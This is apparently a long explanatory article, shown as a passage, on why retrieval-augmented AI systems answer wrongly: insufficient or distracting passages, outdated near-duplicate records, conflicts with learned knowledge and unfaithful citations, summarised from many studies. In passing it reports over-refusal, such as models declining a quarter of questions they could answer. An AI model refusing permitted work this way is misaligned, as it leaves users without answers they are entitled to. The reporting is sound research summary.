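| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
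| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Better search alone would not have prevented all of these errors, since most of the systems gave wrong answers to more than a tenth of the questions even when the text was sufficient. When the text was insufficient, all four systems declined to answer at least half the time, but three gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions. Only 52 pairs had insufficient text, so a single answer changes a system's percentage for that group by about two points.

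Retrieved text also made models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieval and 18.6% with it, although it answered many of the others correctly. Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the study, highlight that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. That comparison overstates the effect, because the 10.2% covers all the questions and the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient text, which were probably harder.

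On the three standard test sets, models did far better with insufficient text than on the hand-labelled pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 41–50% of such questions correctly, compared with 68–89% when the text was sufficient. Often it already knew the answer. But some right answers remained after Joren and colleagues removed the questions that the model could answer closed-book, and they found several reasons:

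- A yes-or-no question, or one with two options, is easy to guess.
- The text may supply one step while the model knows the other. In one case the passages listed a film's actresses, and the model had to know which of them had appeared in a certain television series.
- The text can help the model to interpret an ambiguous question.
- The model that judged sufficiency, or the one that graded the answers, sometimes made a mistake.

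This probably also explains some of the high rescue rates after failed searches in the previous section. A system that declines whenever the text is insufficient will therefore throw away many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The system declined when the predicted risk was above a chosen threshold.

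Using the sufficiency label along with the model's confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of answered questions it got right by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and test set. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. The label didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue, where it got so few answers right that its confidence was enough to predict most of the errors.

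Training Mistral 7B to decline questions when the text was insufficient made it decline less often. It was trained on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, including 400 with insufficient text in which the answer was replaced with "I don't know". Its refusals fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Newer measurements

Current models seem to use sufficient text much better. Hu and colleagues tested eleven models, from open models with 27 billion weights to Claude Fable 5, on 98 questions whose passages contained every needed fact. All eleven scored between 97% and 100%. The researchers also tested ten of them without the passages, and those scored only 16–36%. The reading was easy, with at most three passages per question, and AI agents judged whether the passages were sufficient, with no human expert checking their labels.

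The models differed more when the evidence was partial. On 13 further questions whose passages contained only some of the facts, Qwen3.6-27B gave 12 right answers and Llama 4 Maverick gave 7. In 38% of their responses to all 35 questions with incomplete or missing evidence, nine models claimed support that the passages did not contain. They declined to answer in only 9%. However, the prompt required them always to answer, so these rates are weak evidence of what they would do if they were free to decline.

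Smaller models often answer questions when the documents lack the answer, even if they are told to decline. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions whose answers were in the documents. Larger models can also decline too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

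Judging sufficiency is also harder than the 93% suggests. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the original sufficiency prompt and compared its verdicts within pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence, many of which differed by a single passage. It scored 0.784, where 0.5 is chance, and a scorer built from three small models reached 0.837. GPT-6 Luna was at some disadvantage because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and giving both items in a pair the same verdict counted as half.

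### When the documents are at fault

No search can find a fact that the documents don't contain, however well it ranks them. In the CRAG benchmark, web search covered 93% of the questions written with the web in mind but only 74% of those built from a structured database. Adding results from such a database to five web pages raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.3% and slightly reduced its wrong answers.

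Outdated documents are harder to notice because they resemble the question as closely as current ones do. Several of the failures that Hu and colleagues traced involved a Mexican interest rate. The search had returned official notices about the right rate, from the right publisher and in the right format, but from the wrong date. In another case, the test's reference answer was out of date, and the models had been marked wrong for giving the current figure.

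Documents can also be too general. If someone asks how long passport renewals take at one office in August, the only source available may be a report with the national average for the year. The report is on the right subject but can't answer the question, and a model may give the average as if it applied to that office. Splitting the report into smaller passages won't help, because it doesn't contain the office's August figure.

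### Query rewriting and repeated search

Query rewriting replaces the user's question with one or more searches that better match the documents. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of turning "What's up with Project X?" into separate searches for a status report and for the problems delaying the team. Rewriting can replace the user's words with ones the documents use and split a question that asks for a comparison or list into separate searches.

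Multi-step questions usually need repeated search. If a user asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X, a system may first find a document that gives only the server's ID, which it needs to search for the specifications. Google's system checks after each search whether it has enough evidence and, if not, identifies what is missing and searches again. Google tested the system itself and reports that it answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly while choosing among four document collections, and that its accuracy was up to 34% higher than with Google's standard retrieval.

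A second search can greatly improve the chances in the earlier calculation. If a reworded search finds 80% of the facts that the first one missed, the chance of finding each fact rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of finding all four rises from 41% to 85%. In practice the second search will do worse, because some of the missed facts aren't in any document.

Rewriting a question can also lead the search to the wrong passages. In a method called HyDE, a model writes a guess at the answer, and the system looks for passages similar to the guess. This can work well because a guessed answer resembles a document more than a question does. But if the guess names the wrong person, the system will look for passages about that person. On comparison questions in *SpectRAG* (2026), HyDE had the lowest accuracy of five systems, 55.7% against 66.4% for the best. The systems differed in other ways too,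 so wrong guesses may not be the cause.

In repeated search, an early mistake affects everything that follows. Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the first search picks the 1982 horror film of that name instead of the intended film. The second search will find the date of birth of the horror film's director, giving the system a clear, well-sourced answer about the wrong person. That answer may pass a sufficiency check because each step has a supporting passage. *D²F-ReAG* (2026) also attributes errors in earlier systems to irrelevant text that builds up from one round to the next.

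Checking whether the evidence is sufficient can also cause needless searches. The check in *S2G-RAG* (2026) had a false-positive rate of 6.4% but rejected 31.6% of the evidence sets that were already sufficient. Each rejection leads to another search, which takes time and can add distracting passages.

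## How off-target passages mislead the model

A passage that lacks the answer does no harm if the model ignores it, but it is harder to ignore when it contains something that looks like an answer. If someone asks what color Napoleon's horse was, a passage about Android phones will mislead few models, while one about the color of his wife's horse is riskier. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, who give the horse example in *The Power of Noise* (2024), call such passages distracting.

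### Measuring distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this idea into a score. They show a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer from the passage or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect of passage $p$ on question $q$ is the probability that the model fails to decline:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

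A score of 0.9 means the model has only a 10% chance of declining, when it should always decline. The score takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't generate an answer.

A model may also ignore the instruction and answer correctly from what it learned in training, which would raise the score even though nothing had misled it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since this problem should affect them about equally.

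A passage with a distracting effect of zero can still prevent a right answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that had to answer using only the passages it received. With three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it scored 83.7% with no passages and a different instruction. Even ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy by about six points. Without documents, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but when the search failed to find the answer, it replied "Not enough information".

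### Four kinds of distracting passage

Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distracting passages of four kinds.

| Kind | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Facts close to the question, but not the answer | For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", the birth date of his son Robert |
| Hypothetical | A different answer that applies in another situation | For a question about traditional fifth-anniversary gifts, a week-long hunting trip that couples took in ancient Rome |
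| Negation | A wrong answer, mentioned in order to deny it | A statement that it is a misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings |
| Uncertain statement | A wrong answer with a disclaimer | A statement that the pyramids' builders may have used a sloping bank of earth that wound around them |

On average, uncertain statements were the most distracting and related-topic passages were the least, probably because an uncertain statement directly answers the question, while a related-topic passage gives facts about something else.

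One question in the study was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 for that model but only 0.04 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Across many passages, though, the most distracting ones were largely the same from model to model.

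A passage may also directly contradict what the model learned in training, and the model must then answer from one or the other.

### How much accuracy a distracting passage costs

The study used 4,700 questions from four datasets, including Natural Questions and PopQA, and seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. On Natural Questions, Amiraz and colleagues gave each model the correct passage alone, then added either a weakly distracting passage (a distraction score below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (above 0.8). They averaged results over both orders of the two passages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

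| Model | Correct passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a strong distractor | Loss from the strong distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
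| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

These losses of about 6 to 11 points are closer to a bad case than a typical one, because the researchers selected the passages for their high scores. The models are also old and fairly small by current standards.

Distracting passages do more harm when the correct passage is missing. In tests described in the report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), documents that lacked the answer lowered the model's score on factual questions by 30–40% compared with answering without documents. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

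Amiraz and colleagues also found that training helps. Llama-3.1-8B got 12.8% of Natural Questions right when given five passages that all lacked the answer. After training on 800 questions with highly distracting passages, it got 32.0% right. When one of the passages contained the answer, the same training raised accuracy from 56.7% to 59.8%, but training on ordinary search results raised it more, to about 63%.

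Telling a small model to ignore unhelpful text seems to work less well. Pandey told a 3-billion-parameter model that it could use the passages only if they helped. It scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the standard instruction and 19.5% with no passages. In models of this size or smaller, passages that contained the answer caused about as many errors on questions the models could already answer as ordinary search results did. Such models apparently have trouble with any added text, relevant or not.

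### Why a better search can distract more

Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia, removed every passage that contained or implied the answer, and measured how distracting the rest were. The higher an irrelevant passage ranked, the more distracting it was on average. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting.

When a strong search ranks an irrelevant passage near the top, the passage must look a lot like an answer, so the language model can mistake it for one too. A weak search also returns irrelevant passages, but many are so far off topic that the model can easily ignore them.

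A better search can therefore find more answers and also mislead the model more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak search finds the answer to 60 of 100 questions, and that its passages for the other 40 mislead the model 20% of the time, giving 8 misled answers. A better search finds the answer to 75, but its passages for the other 25 are more convincing and mislead the model 40% of the time, giving 10. The better search is still worth having because it finds evidence for 15 more questions. But the additional misled answers offset some of that gain, and the remaining errors are harder to spot because the passages behind them look relevant.

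### Whether random documents help

More surprisingly, Cuconasu and colleagues also reported that adding random documents to the prompt could improve accuracy. They tested four models with up to 7 billion weights on Natural Questions, placing the correct passage next to the question and random Wikipedia passages before it. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% with no random passages to 48.6% with one, but rose to 58.6% with fourteen. MPT improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon got worse.

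The best-known figure in Cuconasu and colleagues' paper, a 35% gain, comes from a more realistic test in which a correct passage was not guaranteed. Llama 2's score rose 6.6 points, from 18.7% with four retrieved passages to 25.3% after the researchers added fifteen random ones. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped. The researchers suggested that the extra text might keep the model's attention from concentrating on too few words. The entropy of the attention, a measure of how widely it is spread, was about three times as high with random documents as without them, but they said that this did not settle the question.

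Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and looked for their cause. In the original experiments, the prompt called for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the model found none, and output was cut off after fifteen tokens. Many of the wrong answers were cut short or were needless refusals. In some set-ups these failures were more common when the prompt was short, so adding random documents, which lengthened it, seemed to help.

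Llama 3's scores under the original prompt could be misleading. It scored 14.6% with only the correct passage and 68.7% with twelve random passages added, but 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a blank line with an instruction to extract five tokens.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, removed the "NO-RES" instruction, and raised the output limit from five tokens to 100. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the correct passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages added. Across five models, adding these passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Under another prompt, one model, Qwen2.5, still gained about 2 points from random passages.

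So later work has not upheld the claim as a general rule. Some doubt remains, because the tests with improved prompts always included the correct passage, while the 35% gain came from ordinary search results. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) also reports that one kind of meaningless text raised average accuracy by 3.32% in one model and 1.65% in another. But gains this small and dependent on the prompt are a poor reason to add random text to a working system. The finding that random passages do much less harm than distracting ones has held up better. In the original tests, replacing the random passages with fourteen distracting ones lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 41.2%.

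### Robustness with ordinary search results

Many of these experiments used passages that researchers had selected or written to cause trouble. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead used whatever a search of Wikipedia returned. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama models, 1,500 questions from three sets. For each question they ran both keyword and vector search, supplied between 5 and 100 passages, and tried three orders. They measured robustness in three ways:

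- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the closed-book answer.
- Size robustness is the share of cases in which adding passages left the answer at least as good as it had been with any smaller number.
- Order robustness is high when the score stays the same whatever the order of the passages.

Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call this performance surprisingly robust. The scores are good evidence that ordinary search results mislead models less than the worst passages in the distraction experiments do.

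However, a no-degradation rate can make retrieval look safer than it is, because it includes questions that the model already gets wrong closed-book (without retrieval), and those answers can't get worse. Mistral Large lost its right answer on about 14% of questions. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly closed-book, losing 14% of all questions means losing 14/60, or 23%, of its right answers. Mistral Large did worse with retrieval than without it, although it had beaten o3-mini closed-book. Some larger models also had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones, since they had more right answers to lose.

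*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of robustness than the no-degradation rate and reports a less reassuring result. The study generated 48,322 questions from about 400 documents on finance, economics and policy, and changed the documents by removing the answer or rewording the text. If a model did not know the answer and the document no longer contained it, the model had to decline. A wrong answer counted as a failure, whereas the no-degradation rate counts a question as a success if the model gets it wrong both with and without retrieval. Models of every size were least robust to changed documents, and questions that needed several facts were harder than those that needed one.

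### The number and order of passages

When Cuconasu and colleagues placed the correct passage next to the question and added distracting ones before it, Falcon's accuracy fell from 43.3% with no distracting passages to 24.2% with eight. In tests by Cao and colleagues, however, most models improved as the number of retrieved passages grew. The results differ because the model in the first experiment already had the answer, so more passages could only distract it. In ordinary retrieval, a longer list may also contain evidence that a shorter one missed.

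Even then, the average score does not show how many right answers a model loses. With 75 passages instead of 10, Mistral Large and GPT-4o corrected some wrong answers but also missed some questions they had answered correctly before. Their scores would have risen much more if they had kept every right answer they gave with fewer passages. Filtering the passages before the model answers might prevent some of these losses, but asking the model to pick out the relevant passages first did not make it more robust in this study.

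Passage order used to affect accuracy a great deal. With eighteen distracting passages in the prompt, Llama 2 scored 37.8% when the correct passage was next to the question, 23.5% when it was at the far end and 18.0% when it was in the middle. The models that Cao and colleagues tested got similar average scores in all three orders. Most did slightly better with the highest-ranked passage last, closest to the question, though GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the normal order. The best order still varied by question, and nobody can know it in advance.

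### Whether length alone costs accuracy

Retrieving more passages also makes the prompt longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports large performance losses from length in small open models, but smaller and less consistent losses in most tests of commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school arithmetic and 1.0 on a general knowledge exam, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the arithmetic. But blank space is a poor substitute for retrieved passages.

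In the same paper, adding about 26,000 tokens of ordinary essays as filler reduced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's arithmetic score from 70.6% to 35.5%. When the model first copied out the relevant text and then solved the problem from that copy alone, it scored 66.7%, so it could evidently still find the evidence in the long text.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated the effect of prompt length from the effect of topic in newer models. They took 270 questions about long documents, such as financial reports and product manuals, and added either four documents on the same topic, none of which contained the answer, or four unrelated documents of similar length. Both versions made the typical prompt more than three times as long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

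| Model | Correct document alone | With four unrelated documents | With four on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding unrelated documents lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points, so length alone may have a small effect. Adding documents on the same topic lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 by about 6 points each but hardly changed Gemini's. The difference between the effects of related and unrelated documents was statistically significant only for GPT-5 mini, and only when the researchers pooled the tests with two and four added documents. With one run per question, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

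### Near-duplicate records

The hardest passages to tell apart are often versions of the same record from different dates. An organization may publish a financial statement every year with the same headings and wording but different numbers. Last year's statement is accurate, but it gives the wrong answer to a question about this year.

*Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test by Seekr, a company that sells AI systems. Seekr put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama scored 95.0% and Qwen 92.5%. When the prompt also included statements from other years, they scored 85.0% and 87.5%. When the system had to search all the statements itself, accuracy on the questions the models answered was 37.1% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen.

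Most of that last drop came from the search returning the wrong record. With the correct statement present, the losses were only eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. These counts are too small for a precise estimate of the effect, but they fit the other results on distracting passages.

Choe, Kim and Jung (2025) independently found a similar problem with search in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering*. They built a test with 1,595 questions and 145,897 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They found that ordinary retrieval confuses filings with one another and fetches near-duplicates because the filings have repeated wording and similar tables. Their system first searches for the right documents, then for passages within them.

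Splitting documents into passages can make the confusion worse, because a table's year and units often appear only in a heading far above the numbers. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested a splitting method designed for tables on a 780-page financial report. The method reduced the share of passages without units from 18.0% to 0.3%, but 28.9% of the passages with numbers still had no fiscal year. If two such passages give different figures for total liabilities, neither the search nor the model can determine from the text which figure is for the year in question. The developer has to attach the year to each passage before the search.

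## What happens when retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

A financial statement from the wrong year can mislead a model that learned no figure in training. Often, though, the model did learn an answer and the retrieved passage contradicts it, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. The prompt usually contains nothing that shows which answer is right.

### The four cases

If the passport fee rose from 80 to 95 in the spring, either the retrieved passage or the model's learned knowledge may be wrong about the current fee.

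| Passage | Learned knowledge | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Both have 95 | Answer 95 and cite the page |
| Right | Wrong | The fee page has 95, and the model learned 80 | Follow the passage |
| Wrong | Right | An old leaflet has 80, and a newer model learned 95 | Keep the learned answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | A page on first-time applications has 120, and the model learned 80 | Search again or decline |

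No simple rule handles every conflict between a retrieved passage and what the model learned. A model that always follows the passage will give an old fee whenever the search finds an outdated leaflet, adopt a false dictionary note when it translates, or repeat a false claim from the web. If it always keeps its learned answer instead, it will get every fact that has changed since training wrong. Even when the passage and the model agree, both may be out of date, as when an old page and an old model both give the old fee of 80.

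### How often models adopt a false document

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models adopt a wrong answer from the text and how often they keep their own wrong answer when the text is right. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with an excerpt that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in the excerpt, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and compared each model's answers with and without the text. The table gives the results as percentages.

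| Model | Adopted the false document when its learned answer was right | Gave neither answer in that case | Kept a wrong learned answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 |

All six models were much better at accepting a correct document than at rejecting a false one. Whether that is a problem depends on how often the documents are wrong. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is right, and that it is the document's in a share $q$ of conflicts. Always following the document then gives an accuracy of $q$, and always keeping the learned answer gives $1-q$. Claude Opus followed 90.1% of the correct documents and kept 58.5% of its correct learned answers, so its accuracy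 would be

$$0.901\,q + 0.585\,(1-q)$$

This beats both rules when $q$ is between about 32% and 86%. For GPT-4o the range is narrower, from 43% to 77%. If the documents are right more often than the upper limit of the range, always following them would give more right answers on average, but every false document would produce a false answer.

Wu and colleagues found that models were somewhat less likely to give the document's answer when they had assigned a higher probability to their closed-book answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, models gave the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. So models often gave the document's answer even when the probability of their own was close to 100%.

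The size of the error also affected whether the model adopted it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg from one altered document but went back to 20 mg when another gave 300 mg. Highly plausible errors, such as an outdated fee, are therefore more dangerous.

Adding four more documents reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false document's answer from 58.2% to 38.3%. But it also made Claude Opus follow the correct document less often, 77.8% of the time instead of 90.1%. Wu and colleagues also compared the model's learned answer with the answer it gave after reading a document, and kept whichever one the model was more confident in. They adjusted for models being nearly always confident when they have a document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where at least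 one of the two answers was right, though it kept more wrong learned answers than before.

### Newer models and the effect of instructions

Newer models seem to follow the supplied text even more often, at least in a simple test. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer 94–100% of the time, whether the topic was obscure or famous. Llama 4 Maverick did so 94.7% of the time for the least popular topics and 72.0% for the most popular.

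The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly closed-book, so in many of these cases the false sentence didn't conflict with correct knowledge. But in another version, the prompt included the model's closed-book answer, and GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer in 98.2% of the cases where it had been right. The prompt gave no source for the false sentence, so a model could reasonably treat it as something the user wanted it to assume. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how models treat a web page.

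A topic's popularity mattered more when the model had already answered in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer 94.6% of the time for the least popular topics and 71.0% for the most popular. Claude's rates were similar, while Gemini switched about 95% of the time in both groups. Ordinary retrieval is closer to the simpler test, because the model reads the passages before answering.

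Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. When warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge, they did so less often. The rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. The strongest models can evidently keep to what they learned, but if they were told to do so for every question, they would again answer with the old passport fee.

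Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow documents that contradict what they learned. As Jeripity Venkata recounts, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed a single contradicting document about 96% of the time. Longpre's team had swapped one name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still pointed to the original answer. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also attributes the different results to how the passages were made.

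Facts that change may be a special case. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) points out that training data can contain several versions of a changing or disputed fact, which makes the model's own knowledge unstable. *Prompt-Based Abstention* cites a 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues in which facts with more internal conflict were harder to update with a document, so low confidence doesn't always make a model easier to correct.

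### When the search finds the new fact and the answer is still old

The most direct test of changed facts is *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, October 2026). It uses 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for the tested models. They include 62 changes to US drug labels, 52 financial facts such as quarterly revenue, 47 athletes' transfers and 43 deaths. The rest are changes of company officers and reclassified chemicals. Each fact has an old value and a current one, so an outdated answer is easy to recognize.

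Walters and colleagues tested two search conditions. In the deployed condition, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, used OpenAI's own web search. In the frozen condition, for each of 223 facts, Luna and six set-ups of open models received the same ten saved results. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet, the short extract shown under a search link. The ten results always included the page with the current value, and the models could open pages and search their text.

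Search greatly improved accuracy on direct questions. Without it, Luna scored 23.3%, which indicates how many of the changes a model could guess or infer. With the frozen search results, accuracy ranged from 85.8% for Qwen3-8B to 95.4% for gpt-oss-20b. Luna scored 91.8% with those results and 93.5% with its deployed search. These figures exclude replies in which the model declined to answer.

Many answers came from snippets alone. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its deployed searches. In the frozen condition, that share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. The next table combines all seven set-ups in the frozen condition.

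| What the model did | Gave the old value | Cited a page that contradicted its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Reading the page probably explains some but not all of this difference. Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest accuracy on direct questions, also skipped pages most often, so the first row contains more answers from a weak model. Skipping pages also did Luna little visible harm. Luna was slightly more accurate in the deployed condition, even though it opened far fewer pages there than in the frozen condition, where it skipped them only 9.9% of the time.

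A query that contains an outdated answer tends to bring up outdated pages, as happened in the PayPal example. The prompt gave the date as August 8, 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website and with Chriss's name in the query. It got 18 results, opened none of them, and replied that Chriss was chief executive, citing an outdated article on the company's site.

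Sports transfers caused many of the failures. The snippets included the new club for 34 of the 47 players and the old club for 33, so both clubs must have appeared for at least 20 players. A model that read only the snippets had to choose between them. The open models gave the old club in 20.2% of answers based on snippets alone, compared with 2.1% of answers that cited a page they had opened. Drug labels posed a different problem, because the snippets contained the new wording for only 8% of those facts.

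To test whether access to the page was the problem, Walters and colleagues put the player's current Wikipedia page directly in the prompt. With the search menu, Gemma 4 31B had accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. The count for gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, but Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16. This is better evidence than the comparison by reading habits because the same models were tested on the same claims. However, putting the page in the prompt also removed the other nine results, some of which contained the old club, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reading.

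Repeating the question after each opened page also helped, correcting 41 of 157 failed attempts to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Because only failed attempts were retried, some of those corrections may be due to chance.

### How the old answer overtakes the new one

Some models answered with the old club even when the prompt included the current page. Walters and colleagues examined the internals of three open models to see what happened in those cases.

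A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each adjusting the numbers it receives from the layer below. A method called the logit lens converts the numbers at a middle layer into scores for possible next words, as if the model had to answer at that point. The researchers used it and a related method, the Jacobian lens, to track the scores of the old and new clubs across the layers.

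Each prompt began with a short list, labeled as what the model knew about a player, that included the player's old club. A second version of the prompt added the player's current Wikipedia page. For Anthony Gordon, the list gave Newcastle United as his club and the page gave Barcelona. Adding the page raised Barcelona's score in Qwen3-8B and lowered Newcastle's, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle.

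When Qwen3-8B failed to update its answer, the new club was typically ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. Even when the page didn't change the answer, it raised the new club's score, though by less than in the successful cases. It also lowered the old club's score much less. In Qwen3-8B, the average drop was 2.4 points, compared with 7.4 when the model updated its answer.

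This analysis describes the failure without identifying its cause. The late rise of the old club might produce the wrong answer, or it might only reflect something that happened elsewhere in the model. Finding out would require an intervention, such as copying a layer's numbers from a successful run into a failed one and checking whether the answer changes, which Walters and colleagues did not do.

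The prompts also stated the old club, so the analysis can't separate what the model learned in training from what it read in the list. The analysis covers only club names, and Gemma failed only nine times. In a third to a half of the replies, the method didn't track the word fragment that began the model's answer.

### Answers that mix two sources

A conflict can also end in an answer that matches neither source. When *ClashEval* asked in what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives, GPT-4o answered 1975 without a document. With a document that gave 1987, it answered 1977. The correct year was 1976. One case can't show that the model combined the two dates. When the learned answer was right and the document was false, answers that matched neither source made up 6.5% of GPT-4o's replies and 26.3% of Llama 3's.

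A longer answer may use both the retrieved fact and the learned one. An answer about passports could give the new fee of 95 in its first line and then put the cost for a family of four at 320, which is four times the old fee of 80. Each statement comes from a real source, so checking one sentence at a time might miss the contradiction.

### Citations that do not match the sentence

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the value in the answer. This rarely happened with current answers but usually happened with outdated ones, where the cited page often gave the right answer. On direct questions that asked for sources, 27 of 33 citations for outdated values were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for current ones.

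On ordinary questions, a claim is much more often missing from the page the model cites than contradicted by it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. The page supported the claim in 61.2% of cases, contradicted it in 1.1%, and did not contain it in 24.5%. In most of the remaining cases, the model overstated the source or took a claim out of context. Some of the missing claims may still be true, if they came from learned knowledge.

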